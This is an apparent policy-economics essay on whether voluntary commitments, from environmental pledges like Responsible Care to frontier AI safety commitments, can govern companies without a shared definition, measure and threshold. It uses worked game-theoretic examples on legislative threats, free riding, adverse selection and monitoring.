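# Can voluntary commitments govern different kinds of companies without shared criteria?

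## What voluntary commitments are and what it means to share criteria

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about conduct that no law requires a company to make. The companies that make it are its signatories. Governments and trade associations have relied on pledges most heavily in environmental policy. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) traces them to Japan in the 1950s and their worldwide rise to the 1990s. By 2010 the most popular scheme, an environmental management standard called ISO 14001, had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries. Most of what researchers know about pledges therefore comes from polluting industries.

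Governments have since turned to pledges for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts 16 signatories to the commitments that the White House secured from 2023 on. A 2024 summit in Seoul produced a further set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

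### Who writes the promise

*Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) sorts pledges into three forms by how much the government is involved.

In a unilateral commitment, a company or its trade association writes the terms alone. The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry started in 1984, after a series of major accidents had turned public opinion against it. Börkey and Lévêque found that industry initiatives of this kind typically set qualitative aims and don't provide for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. AI developers' safety frameworks are also unilateral commitments. In a safety framework, a company publishes its own policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. A company can also withdraw a commitment of this kind without anyone else's agreement.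 Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped that commitment in 2025.

In a public voluntary programme, a government agency sets the terms and companies choose whether to accept them. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* describes an early American example, the 33/50 programme of 1991. The Environmental Protection Agency picked 17 toxic chemicals and invited companies to help cut releases from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Agencies often offer an incentive, such as a logo, technical help or tax relief.

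In a negotiated agreement, industry and government bargain over a target and a timetable, and the government usually agrees to hold back new legislation as long as industry meets the target. A 1996 European Commission inventory found more than 300 such agreements in the European Union, about two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. The Dutch government signed a contract with each participating company and tied it to the company's operating licence, so a company that fell behind faced consequences individually. German agreements were almost all non-binding and held the industry responsible as a whole. If the industry missed its target, new legislation would apply to every company, including those that had done their part.

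The forms overlap, since nearly every programme involves some discussion between companies and officials. The White House and Seoul commitments most resemble the negotiated form, but they lack the contract that made the Dutch version binding.

### One sentence, several obligations

Signatories can differ in size, compliance costs, business model, place in the supply chain and legal jurisdiction. Any of these differences can make the same commitment require different things of different companies. For example, several manufacturers might promise to cut energy use per tonne of product by 20 percent. A company with forty-year-old furnaces may meet the target by replacing them when it would have done so anyway. A competitor that bought new furnaces last year may have no affordable way to meet it.

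A commitment can require nothing of companies with certain business models. One of the 2023 White House commitments is to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can tell where they came from. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 signatories the full score on it, but only eight of the 16 developed models that produce sound or images, and many of the rest met the commitment only because they had nothing to mark. Another of the commitments covers the security of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Some of its signatories largely do not develop models.

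Potoski and Prakash note that small companies often join a programme because a large customer presses them to, and then lack the managers or the knowledge to carry it out. Penalising these companies will not give them the managers or knowledge they need.

Responsible Care spread from Canada to more than 30 countries, with national associations deciding its content themselves. Börkey and Lévêque compared the Canadian and French versions. In Canada, members had to follow six codes of practice, and from 1993 a team of four people, two of them from outside the industry, assessed each plant. A company's failure to honour the codes could also count against it in a pollution lawsuit. The French association only recommended its codes and relied on companies to report on themselves, and French courts gave the codes no weight. The association had adopted the programme in 1990 without a recent accident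 or a threat of legislation to prompt it.

The Dutch government tried to build such differences into its agreements. In sectors it judged uniform, the trade association drafted one standard plan. In those it judged mixed, such as chemicals, each company drafted its own plan, which the licensing authority had to approve. Of 125 chemical companies, 114 joined, and the authorities approved 108 plans. The companies still ended up with roughly the same emission targets, which suggests that it is hard to tailor a collective commitment once competitors can see each other's targets.

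### Definition, measure, threshold

Signatories share criteria when they use the same definition of what they promise, the same way to measure it and the same threshold for deciding whether they have kept the promise. Such criteria become a harmonised standard when a recognised standards body writes them down and adopts them.

Trains make a convenient example. Suppose the railways of several countries all promise that their trains will run on time.

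The railways first need to define which trains count. In Imperial College London's *Trains that run on time, true or false?*, a researcher at a railway strategy centre says that one railway may record a cancelled train as late, while another may leave it out of its data. The railways then need a measure of punctuality, including where on the route to check it. When BBC's *Reality Check* compared Britain with Switzerland, the British regulator looked only at arrival at the final destination, while the Swiss measured a different kind of punctuality. A train that ran late through every earlier station but caught up before the last one would have been punctual by the British measure. Finally, the railways need a threshold for lateness. At the time of the BBC's comparison, a Swiss train was late after three minutes and a British one after five, or after ten on a longer journey. Austria's ÖBB,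 in *Punctuality is key*, allows passenger trains five minutes and freight trains 30. The railways would also have to settle what share of trains must be punctual to meet the commitment.

A common threshold gives inconsistent results without a common definition. For example, a railway might schedule 100 trains, run 90 on time and six late, and cancel four. If cancelled trains count as late, its score is 90 percent. If they are excluded, its score is 90 out of 96, or just under 94 percent. The same service would therefore miss a 92 percent threshold under the first definition and meet it under the second. Worse, a railway that excludes cancellations could reach 100 percent by cancelling the six late trains as well.

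The reverse gap would arise just as easily if railways agreed on how to record every arrival and published the figures in one format without ever setting a limit on late trains. Passengers could then compare the railways, but nobody could say which had kept its commitment.

Real pledges have gaps like these. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites a review of two American climate programmes by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Only 38 of 74 participants had set an emission goal. Some goals limited total emissions and others emissions per unit of output, over different periods and with different reporting rules. A company can meet the second kind of goal while its total emissions rise. In 1996 the French aluminium producer Péchiney agreed to cut its energy-related carbon dioxide per tonne of metal by 19 percent, but it expected output to grow by 30 percent,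 so its total carbon dioxide emissions would still have risen.

Companies can share criteria without all having to do the same amount. Under a Danish scheme of the 1990s, a company in heavy industry that wanted relief from the carbon tax had to pay for an independent energy audit and then make every energy-saving investment that the auditor expected to pay for itself in less than four years. Other eligible companies had a limit of six years. Each group had one rule, but the cost to each company depended on what the auditor found in its plant. Criteria can also be divided into tiers. LEED, an American programme for green buildings, has four levels, from Certified to Platinum, so different kinds of members can choose how much to take on and outsiders can still see what each of them chose.

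### Checks and penalties are something else

Criteria specify what a company must do to keep a commitment. Verification is checking whether the company has kept it, and third-party verification is a check by someone independent of the company. A sanction is the consequence for a company that fails to keep its commitment. Potoski and Prakash make a similar distinction between a programme's standards and its "swords", by which they mean outside audits, public disclosure and penalties.

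A pledge can have any of these without the others. German industry's 1996 climate declaration had an independent monitor, the economic research institute RWI, but no common unit. The potassium industry promised to cut its total by 25 percent, while the cement industry promised a cut of 20 percent per unit of output. The Canadian version of Responsible Care had common codes, outside assessors and the power to expel members. The assessors checked whether a plant had put the codes into practice but not what it emitted, and by 1998 the association had never expelled anyone. Under the Danish scheme, a company that failed to carry out its agreement had to pay back the tax it had saved.

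A review of 61 mostly American environmental programmes, summarised by the IPCC, found that two thirds did not require participants to set targets and show that they had met them, and almost half did not require monitoring. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which covers more than 400 programmes worldwide, points out that weak monitoring lets companies avoid meeting a strong standard, while a weak standard lets a programme claim as much as stricter ones, and consumers have trouble telling the difference.

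### What it takes to govern

A pledge governs a company if the company behaves differently than it would have without the pledge. This is a stricter test than whether the company kept its promise.

The distinction between compliance and effectiveness comes from the study of treaties. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines compliance as a match between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as how far the rule produces the desired change in behaviour. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. The quotas restrained hardly anyone, and reported compliance was almost perfect, though it later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Several former Soviet states later complied perfectly with environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed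 and their factories were polluting less.

Compliance and effectiveness can occur in any combination. If a company promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 30 percent, but would otherwise have cut them by five percent, it has broken its promise, yet the promise still reduced emissions. Scholars worry more about commitments that are kept but change little. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains that states write the international rules that bind them, and so may agree to "shallow" commitments that ask for little change. Companies that draft or negotiate their own pledges can do the same.

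German industry's climate pledge had a numerical target, a base year and an independent monitor, but it was still a shallow commitment. Börkey and Lévêque cite a calculation that the target amounted to an improvement in energy efficiency of 1.2 percent a year between 1987 and 2005, while German industry had improved by 1.8 percent a year from 1970 to 1993. Compounded over 18 years, the pledge would cut energy use per unit of output by about a fifth, and the earlier rate would cut it by more than a quarter. Past trends do not have to continue, and the cheapest savings may already have been made. But in the cement industry, the only branch with long enough records to check, Resources reports that annual gains under the pledge were about the same as the average of the previous two decades.

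Nobody can observe what companies would have done without a commitment, so researchers usually compare companies that joined with companies that did not. According to the IPCC, the best performers are often the ones that join, so members can look better than non-members even if the programme does nothing, which researchers call a selection effect. Careful estimates tend to attribute less of the improvement to the pledge. For the Dutch energy agreements, one study cited by the IPCC attributed between 25 and 50 percent of manufacturers' energy savings to the agreements and their supporting measures, which implies that at least half of the savings would have happened without them.

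Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and each has different limits. Economic models show what profit-seeking companies would do given certain costs, rewards and threats, but not whether real companies face them. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause by changing one rule and holding everything else constant, but volunteers playing for small sums only roughly resemble corporations. Statistical evaluations measure real companies and can estimate the size of an effect, provided that the comparison group is a fair guide to what members would otherwise have done. Case histories follow an industry over decades and show the order in which accidents, criteria, inspections and laws arrived, but a single history cannot show which of them had an effect. The record of the AI commitments is the most directly relevant evidence but also the most limited. It shows what companies promised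 and what they chose to publish over a few years, with no obvious comparison group of similar companies that promised nothing.

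## Economic theory: why firms join a pledge and whether they keep it

Economists who model pledges usually assume that companies care only about profit. Some managers may want to do good at their shareholders' expense, but Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, expects this to be rare, because shareholders can replace such managers and rivals can undersell their companies. A company that pays to keep a promise therefore needs something in return, usually a better reputation or a way of avoiding a law that would cost it more.

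### The threat of a law

When a government asks for a pledge, companies have to guess what happens if they refuse. The government may respond with legislation, a prospect economists call a background threat. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when this threat is strong.

An earlier paper, Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, sets out the choice for a single company. A food producer can adopt a system for preventing contamination now, or wait and see whether the government requires it. If it waits, a law arrives with probability r. The company volunteers if doing so has at least as high an expected payoff as waiting:

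Bv + S − Cv − qL ≥ r(Bm − Cm − qL) + (1 − r)(Bo − pL)

Bv, Bm and Bo are what the company earns in sales and goodwill if it acts voluntarily, acts under a law or does nothing. Cv and Cm are the costs of acting voluntarily and under a law, and S is any subsidy for volunteers. L is what the company loses if contamination occurs. The probability of contamination is q if the system is in place and p, which is higher, if it is not.

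If a law is certain (r = 1), the company volunteers even without a subsidy. Segerson assumes that volunteering costs no more than obeying a law and earns at least as much goodwill. The cost is no higher because a volunteer can pick the cheapest method. If there is no chance of a law and no subsidy, the company volunteers only when the extra sales and the reduced risk of loss cover the cost.

If we leave out goodwill, subsidies and contamination losses, a company prefers the pledge when Cv ≤ r × Cm, where Cv is the cost of keeping the pledge, Cm is the cost of obeying a law, and r is the company's estimate of the probability of a law. Suppose the pledge would cost one company 6 and the law would cost it 10. It prefers the pledge if it thinks the probability of a law is above 0.6. A second company would also pay 10 under the law, but its plant is harder to adapt, so the pledge would cost it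 9. It prefers the pledge only if it thinks the probability is above 0.9. If both estimate the probability at 0.75, the first joins and the second refuses, even though the pledge and the possible law are the same for both.

A government can make up for a weak threat by subsidizing firms that volunteer. A subsidy of 2 per volunteer, or goodwill worth the same amount, would lower the two thresholds to 0.4 and 0.7.

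### Bargaining over how much to promise

The pledge in that example has fixed terms, but in a negotiated agreement the two sides also have to settle how much the company will do. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents the best-known model of this bargain, and *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) examines the role of the threat in it.

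A regulator and a company negotiate over how much pollution the company will remove. If they agree, the company makes the agreed cut and no law follows. If they fail to agree, the legislature passes a law with some probability. The company will therefore refuse any cut that costs it more than it expects to lose if talks fail. The regulator will refuse any cut that leaves society worse off than it could expect to be if talks fail. They can agree on any cut that neither would refuse.

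An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose each unit of pollution removed is worth 20 to the public, and removing *a* units costs the company *a*², so five units cost 25 and ten cost 100. The best cut for society is ten units, because the tenth costs 19 and the eleventh would cost 21. A law would require those ten units but add 25 in paperwork and inspections, for a total cost of 125. The regulator cares about the public's benefit minus the company's costs.

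| Probability of a law | Smallest cut the regulator accepts | Largest cut the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 units | 5 units |
| 0.5 | 2.1 units | 7.9 units |
| 0.8 | 3.7 units | 10 units |
| 1 | 5 units | 11.2 units |

A deal is possible in every row, because an agreement avoids the 25 that would be wasted under the law. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that, with a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. Both limits rise as a law becomes more likely, so a stronger threat generally produces a larger cut.

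The size of the agreed cut between the limits depends on the two sides' bargaining power. If the regulator can make a final offer, it gets the largest cut the company would accept, and it can reach the social optimum of ten units once the probability of a law is 0.8. If the company can make the final offer, it makes only the smallest cut the regulator would accept, which is five units even when a law is certain. Segerson and Miceli therefore conclude that a strong enough threat of a law makes the social optimum possible but doesn't guarantee it.

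An agreement can also leave more pollution than the law would have. If the probability of legislation is 0.8, waiting for it would remove eight units of pollution on average, but a company with more bargaining power than the regulator could get an agreement to remove only 3.7. The regulator would accept because the smaller cut costs so much less.

This reasoning assumes a regulator who wants the best for society, but real officials may also want a quick success to announce or fear a long fight in the legislature. In *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, Hansen (1997) compared several simple models of policymaking and warned that some agreements could raise companies' costs and still leave society worse off.

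### Getting ahead of the law

Companies sometimes act before anyone has threatened them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) suggests that they do so to pre-empt a law. Citizens who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is costly. If companies clean up somewhat on their own, what citizens could still gain from a law may no longer justify a campaign.

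Pre-emption need not hurt the public. Suppose that, in the last example, a campaign for the law would certainly succeed but would cost the public 60. The law would bring benefits of 200, or 140 after the cost of the campaign. If the company voluntarily removes seven units, the public already has benefits of 140, and a campaign would add only 60, which is what it would cost. The public is as well off as if it had campaigned and won, and the company pays 49 instead of 125.

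The result depends on who would campaign. Suppose the organisers bear the whole cost of the campaign but care about only half of the benefits, because the rest go to people they don't represent. The company can now deter them by removing four units, because the remaining six are worth only 60 to the organisers, which is what the campaign would cost them. The public as a whole ends up with 80 instead of 140. It would lose even more if officials had been ready to legislate without a campaign and dropped the bill because of the company's action, since the law would then have brought the full 200.

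Economists disagree about how often pledges displace something better. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) models a fight between environmental and industry lobbies, whose spending determines how likely the legislature is to adopt a pollution limit. In this model, an agreement that improves welfare always emerges, and it is more efficient than the limit would have been. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) considers programmes that governments adopt because political opposition has ruled out a tax. Such a programme may be weak, but it does the public little harm because there would have been no tax without it. The worst case for the public is a weak pledge that stops a law with a good chance of passing.

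### Why some companies stay out

The models so far treat the industry as a single company. In practice, a law usually applies to every company in an industry, so a pledge that prevents a law benefits all of them, including those that never joined. Companies therefore have an incentive to free ride, or benefit from the pledge without contributing to it.

Suppose an industry has five companies. Keeping the pledge would cost each company 6, and obeying a law would cost each 10. The government will not pass the law if at least four companies join the pledge. If fewer join, the pledge lapses before anyone has spent anything, and the government passes the law with probability 0.8, so each company's expected cost is 8. Each company's best choice depends on what the other four do.

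| Other companies that join | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 6 | 8 |
| Two or fewer | 8 | 8 |

If all five have joined, any one of them can save 6 by leaving, because the pledge will survive without it. Once one has left, each of the other four has good reason to stay, because it knows that leaving would make the pledge fail and raise its own expected cost from 6 to 8. The pledge therefore settles at four members and one free rider. Every company would prefer to be the free rider, and the numbers don't determine which one will be.

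Differences between the companies can either help the pledge form or prevent it. If one of the five would have to pay 9 to keep the pledge, it will stay out, since it expects a law to cost it only 8. The other four then join. But if two companies would have to pay 9, neither will join, and the pledge fails because it needs a fourth member. Each of the five then faces an expected cost of 8, or 40 in total, whereas a pledge with four members would have cost the industry 27. The other three could save the pledge by paying one of the two a little over 1 to join, but each would prefer somebody else to pay.

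Dawson and Segerson analysed this problem for an industry of any size in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003). In their model, a regulator sets a limit on the industry's total emissions and promises not to tax emissions if companies meet it voluntarily. Companies that join share the required cuts equally, and the rest carry on as before.

In the simplest example, two identical companies each emit 10 units and earn a profit of $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16. Under a tax of $4 per unit, each company would cut its emissions to 8 and earn $96 before the tax and $64 after it. If both join the pledge, each also cuts to 8 but keeps the full $96. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 to meet the target alone and earns $84, while the other earns $100.

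The two companies would earn the most in total if both joined, but that arrangement won't last, because either could raise its profit from 96 to 100 by dropping out. The other will then stay, because it earns 84 by staying and would earn only 64 under the tax if it left too. The industry therefore meets its target through one company's efforts alone.

The same logic holds in a larger industry. Dawson and Segerson found that the only stable pledge that meets the target has the smallest membership at which members do at least as well as under the tax. If more companies joined, one could leave without making the pledge fail, and if fewer joined, the members would be better off paying the tax. At least one group of this size always exists, so free riding does not have to make a pledge fail. Segerson and Miceli, however, found that free riding could make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson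 also found that a pledge can fail because an industry in which nobody joins is sometimes stable too, as with a target of 12 units in the two-company example.

Free riding also makes the target more expensive to meet. In the two-company example, cutting emissions by four units costs 16 when one company does it alone and 8 when they split the work. The industry still prefers the pledge because it avoids the tax, but society pays more for the same reduction.

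Free riders may often be companies whose absence attracts little notice. Dawson and Segerson cite a European survey that found a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized companies when a trade association negotiated for an industry. In Responsible Care, according to Lenox, the companies that stayed out tended to be small or to produce few chemicals. A large company has more difficulty free riding, since its absence may be enough to prompt legislation.

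These results depend on a target that the regulator can measure across the whole industry. Each member stays because it can see that its leaving would make the industry miss the target. Without such a target, companies cannot tell how many members are enough, and each can much more easily believe that the pledge has enough members without it.

### Reputation as a benefit for members

A whole industry benefits when it avoids a law or improves its public image. Lenox compares an industry's reputation to common land. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, other chemical companies also lost stock market value. Outsiders could not easily tell a careful company from a careless one. The damage extended to companies that had spent money on safety, and any improvement in the industry's reputation would also have helped those that had not. Trout (2025),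 in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects frontier AI companies to face the same problem after a major accident.

Potoski and Prakash explain why companies might join anyway. They treat a voluntary programme as a club, which in economics means an arrangement, such as a swimming club, whose benefits many members can enjoy at once but which can exclude outsiders. In a voluntary programme, the benefit is the programme's good name. Only members may use its certificate or logo to advertise that they helped to produce cleaner air, even though everyone breathes that air.

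This changes the fifth company's choice in the example above. With four others already in the pledge, joining would cost it 6 and staying out would cost nothing. If customers who trust the logo would bring it 7 in extra profit, it would gain 1 by joining and have no reason to free ride. All five companies would join even without the threat of a law. If the logo were worth only 4, joining would leave the company 2 worse off. It would then join only if the pledge needed it and the threat of a law were strong enough to make up the difference.

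The club account therefore explains pledges in industries that face no serious threat of legislation, but only where there is an audience that can recognise members and cares about membership. A company that sells to the public under its own brand may gain a lot from a membership logo. One that sells an ingredient to other manufacturers may gain little, unless its customers insist on membership. The same pledge can be worth different amounts to different signatories, even if it costs each of them the same amount.

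Membership does not prove good conduct. If outsiders reward companies for belonging but cannot see what they do, a company can collect the reward without keeping its commitments. Lenox points out that companies with poor records may then have the most to gain from joining, a problem called adverse selection.

### Keeping the promise

Economists call the pledges in Dawson and Segerson's model "self-enforcing". McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, object that the term is misleading because it means only that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Dawson and Segerson assume that members make the cuts they promised, even though each would earn more by signing up and quietly carrying on as before.

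McEvoy and Stranlund therefore added an independent inspector, whom the members pay to check on them and penalise any that cheat. The expense prevents some pledges from forming, but those that do form have more members. Suppose that inspections in the five-company example cost 9 a year in total. Four members would each pay 6 for their cuts and 2.25 for inspections. That total of 8.25 is more than the 8 each expects to lose without a pledge. Five members would each pay only 7.80. The pledge is now worth having only if everyone joins, so nobody can free ride. If inspections cost more than 10, even five members would do better without the pledge.

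Many pledges have no inspector, but companies may still keep them because they will be dealing with each other for years. Suppose a member of the four-company pledge skips its cuts for a year and saves 6. The others find out and give up on the pledge. After that, the cheating company's expected cost is 8 a year instead of 6. The company does better to keep its promise if it gives next year's costs at least 75 percent as much weight as this year's. A company that may run out of money within two years would probably cheat.

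Companies can build trust with customers in a similar way. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a company that sells to consumers who cannot check how clean its products are. The company offers low quality if it sells to them only once, but it may offer better quality to build a reputation if it expects to sell to them repeatedly.

Abandoning the pledge is a clumsy way to punish a cheat because it also hurts the honest members. If one of five members cheated, the other four would each face a cost of 6 if they carried on and 8 if the pledge collapsed, so they would do better to carry on. A company that expects them to do so can cheat without fear of this punishment. A threat to penalise only the offender is more believable. Lenox gives examples from other trades. New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished,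 and the medieval Champagne fairs expelled traders who broke their agreements.

Modern companies have fewer ways to punish a member that breaks its pledge. They may not destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law forbids them to organise a boycott. A member that faces a penalty can also leave the programme. The remaining penalties are expulsion and bad publicity, which hurt only if membership was worth something.

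For this to work, rivals have to see quickly what each member did. In the example, if the others needed two years to notice the cheating, the company would save 6 in each of those years before it lost anything. It would then keep its promise only if it gave next year's costs at least 87 percent as much weight as today's. Rivals also have to agree on what they have seen, since a company that punishes alone risks looking like the one that broke the pledge. Agreement is harder if each company has its own idea of what it promised.

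Lenox notes that outsiders often cannot observe a company's environmental performance, and that the few measures available are often ambiguous or impossible to compare. Competitors may know more, but they still have to tell cheating from bad luck. A plant's emissions may rise because its owner stopped trying or because a filter broke. If the other members treat every bad year as a breach, they may abandon a pledge that everyone was trying to keep, but accepting every excuse would let a cheating member use the same excuses.

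## Economic theory: what changes when each firm uses its own criteria

In the five-company example, keeping the pledge costs each member 6, and everyone can see who has kept it. Both assumptions may fail if the companies share no definition, measure or threshold. Each company then decides for itself what it promised, and its rivals, its customers and the government have to guess what it decided.

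### Companies choose the cheapest reading

Suppose five AI companies promise to test their models for severe risks before release. One might have outside experts test for three months, at a cost of 6 units. Another might run an automated test overnight, at a cost of 1 unit. Both can truthfully say they tested. A company that cares only about profit will choose the cheapest interpretation it can defend in public.

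Signatures are also easier to collect when companies can interpret a pledge in ways that cost them little. A company that would have refused a pledge costing 9 will join one that costs 1. Full membership is therefore weak evidence that a pledge works, because a vague pledge can attract the whole industry, and so have no free riders, simply by requiring so little.

A company can choose the cheaper reading of a commitment without acting in bad faith. A manager who must justify the budget can usually find a respectable argument for the less expensive test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that frontier AI companies define safety, evaluate whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results. Such a company can even choose its definition after seeing how its model performed.

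Competition makes the problem worse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. A pledge is supposed to stop this, but Anterola, Ball and colleagues argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that when thresholds are not comparable, a company can weaken its own and still claim to have made much the same commitment as its competitors. Its competitors then feel pressure to weaken theirs too.

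### Rivals cannot tell a breach from a different reading

In economics, a relational contract is an informal understanding that rests on repeated dealings. It needs credibility, meaning each side believes the other will keep its promises. According to SIOE, a society of institutional economists, it also needs clarity, a shared understanding of what counts as a breach. Without clarity, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* puts it, there may be no "bright line" between defection and non-defection.

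An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose one company in five is a cheater, and rivals see a company release a product at a certain level of risk. Cheaters do this 80 percent of the time. Under a shared threshold, that level is over the limit, and honest companies release only by mistake, 5 percent of the time. Under private thresholds, many honest companies think the same level acceptable, and they release 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 companies, we would see:

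| | Shared threshold | Private thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters that release (out of 20) | 16 | 16 |
| Honest companies that release (out of 80) | 4 | 48 |
| All companies that release | 20 | 64 |
| Chance that a company that releases is a cheater | 16/20 = 80% | 16/64 = 25% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of cheating after a release:

Shared threshold: (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%

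Private thresholds: (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%

Before the release, a rival would have put the chance of cheating at 20 percent. Under private thresholds, the release barely changes that estimate.

If the rival can punish the company, for example by criticising it publicly, it gains 6 from punishing a cheater, because this protects the pledge. It loses 6 from punishing an honest company, because it looks malicious and invites retaliation. With a shared threshold, the rival expects to gain 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6, so it punishes. With private thresholds, it expects 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 6 = −3, so it stays quiet. More generally, when the chance that the company cheated is 80 percent, the rival will punish unless it would lose more than four times as much from a mistake as it would gain from a correct punishment. At 25 percent, it will punish only if it would lose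 less than a third as much as it would gain.

A cheater can work this out too, and so can an honest company that is wondering whether to stay honest. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* gives a condition for keeping a promise that depends on how far a company trusts the other side:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Let p be the probability that the other company keeps its promise. A company's payoff is a = 10 if both companies keep the promise, b = 2 if only it does, c = 12 if only the other does, and d = 4 if neither does. Without punishment, the company does better to break its promise whatever the other does. Now suppose an honest rival punishes every release at the risky level, which reduces the offender's payoff by 5. A cheater makes such a release 80 percent of the time, so c falls by 4, to 8. If we ignore mistaken punishments, the company will keep its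 promise as long as p is above one half. Private thresholds remove the punishment, so the company again does better to break its promise, however high p is.

Watching for longer may not help rivals identify a cheater. It would help if honest companies released at random 60 percent of the time, though it would take ten releases in a row to raise the probability of cheating above 80 percent. But an honest company's threshold probably doesn't change at random. If three in five honest companies have lenient thresholds, those three will release every time, and no number of releases will distinguish a cheater from them.

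Private criteria do much less harm if they happen to be similar. If honest companies released only 10 percent of the time, a release would still imply a 67 percent chance of cheating. Rivals can also manage well enough with different thresholds if they know each other's.

Price-fixers also need to see what their partners do. Rojas's *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* found that knowing rivals' actions was a key factor in sustaining collusion in experiments on repeated competition. The players in those experiments had well-defined actions to observe, but companies with private criteria may see a rival's action perfectly and still not know whether it broke a promise.

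### Customers cannot tell good signatories from bad

The term "adverse selection" comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often those who expect to claim. Similarly, a pledge can appeal most to the firms that do least to meet it if customers reward membership without knowing what each member does.

Suppose a strict version of the pledge costs a company 6 to keep, and a lax version costs 1. Customers would pay 10 extra for the strict version and 2 extra for the lax one. If they could tell the versions apart, a strict member would earn 4 after costs and a lax one 1. If they can't, they pay every member the average of those amounts, which is 6.8 when there are three strict members and two lax ones. Each strict member then earns 0.8 and each lax one 5.8.

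This attracts more lax companies. When one more joins, the average falls to 6 and the strict members earn nothing. When another joins, it falls to about 5.4 and the strict members lose money, so they will either leave or become lax. Only lax members remain, and customers who have realized this pay just 2 for a company's membership.

Lenox separates this from moral hazard, in which a company joins with good intentions but makes less effort once it has the benefits of membership. He also describes "loners", companies that behave well but stay outside a programme. Joining a group with a poor record could damage the reputation of some loners. He reports that dirtier companies tended to join Responsible Care.

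*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) models what buyers can learn from a label when they don't know how demanding its standard is. Suppose product quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the standard. If buyers know the standard, they expect quality of 0.75 on average for labelled products and 0.25 for unlabelled ones. If they don't know it, they expect 0.67 and 0.33. The label then makes less difference to expected quality, so companies have less reason to pay for certification.

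The estimates move closer together because a label tells a buyer about the standard as well as the product: the product may be good, or the standard may be easy. In the example, the buyer's estimate of the standard falls from 0.5 to 0.33 once a product has met it. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he did not want to join a club that would accept him. The effect is strongest for companies with bad reputations, because when one of them earns the label, people conclude that the label must be easy to get. Such a company therefore has little reason to improve, even though a believable label would be worth more to it than to any other company.

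Adding labels makes things worse if buyers don't know which ones are hard to earn. A label then shows only that the company met the easiest of the standards. With four labels in the example, buyers expect labelled products to have quality of about 0.58, hardly higher than they would expect from a product they know nothing about. They expect unlabelled products to have quality of only 0.17, since these failed even the easiest standard. So companies may feel they have to pay for a label even though buyers learn little from it. As the number of labels grows, what buyers learn falls towards zero.

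A pledge with private criteria resembles a market where each signatory has its own label, except that all the labels have the same name. The analogy is weaker if the customers are large businesses, and Harbaugh and colleagues say their model fits consumer markets best. A bank buying an AI system can ask detailed questions before it signs a contract, but it may still struggle to judge the answers, because even the developers of these systems have trouble measuring their safety.

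### Governments cannot tell when the pledge has failed

In the five-company example, companies spend 6 on keeping the pledge because they expect its failure to cost them 8. This assumes the government knows when the pledge has failed. If it notices only half the time, the expected cost of failure is 4, and the companies will let the pledge fail. The government has to notice at least three failures in four for the threat to work.

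The government also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose it notices 90 percent of failures but mistakes a success for a failure 20 percent of the time, and a company cannot recover what it spent on the pledge if a law follows. Breaking the pledge then costs a company an average of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, while keeping it costs an average of 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.6. The companies do better to break the pledge, even though the government is willing to legislate and usually judges correctly.

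A government without a shared threshold can easily make either mistake, because every signatory can show that it met its own version of the pledge, and a critic can always find a stricter version that nobody met. Officials who want to avoid a fight in the legislature have a reason to believe the signatories.

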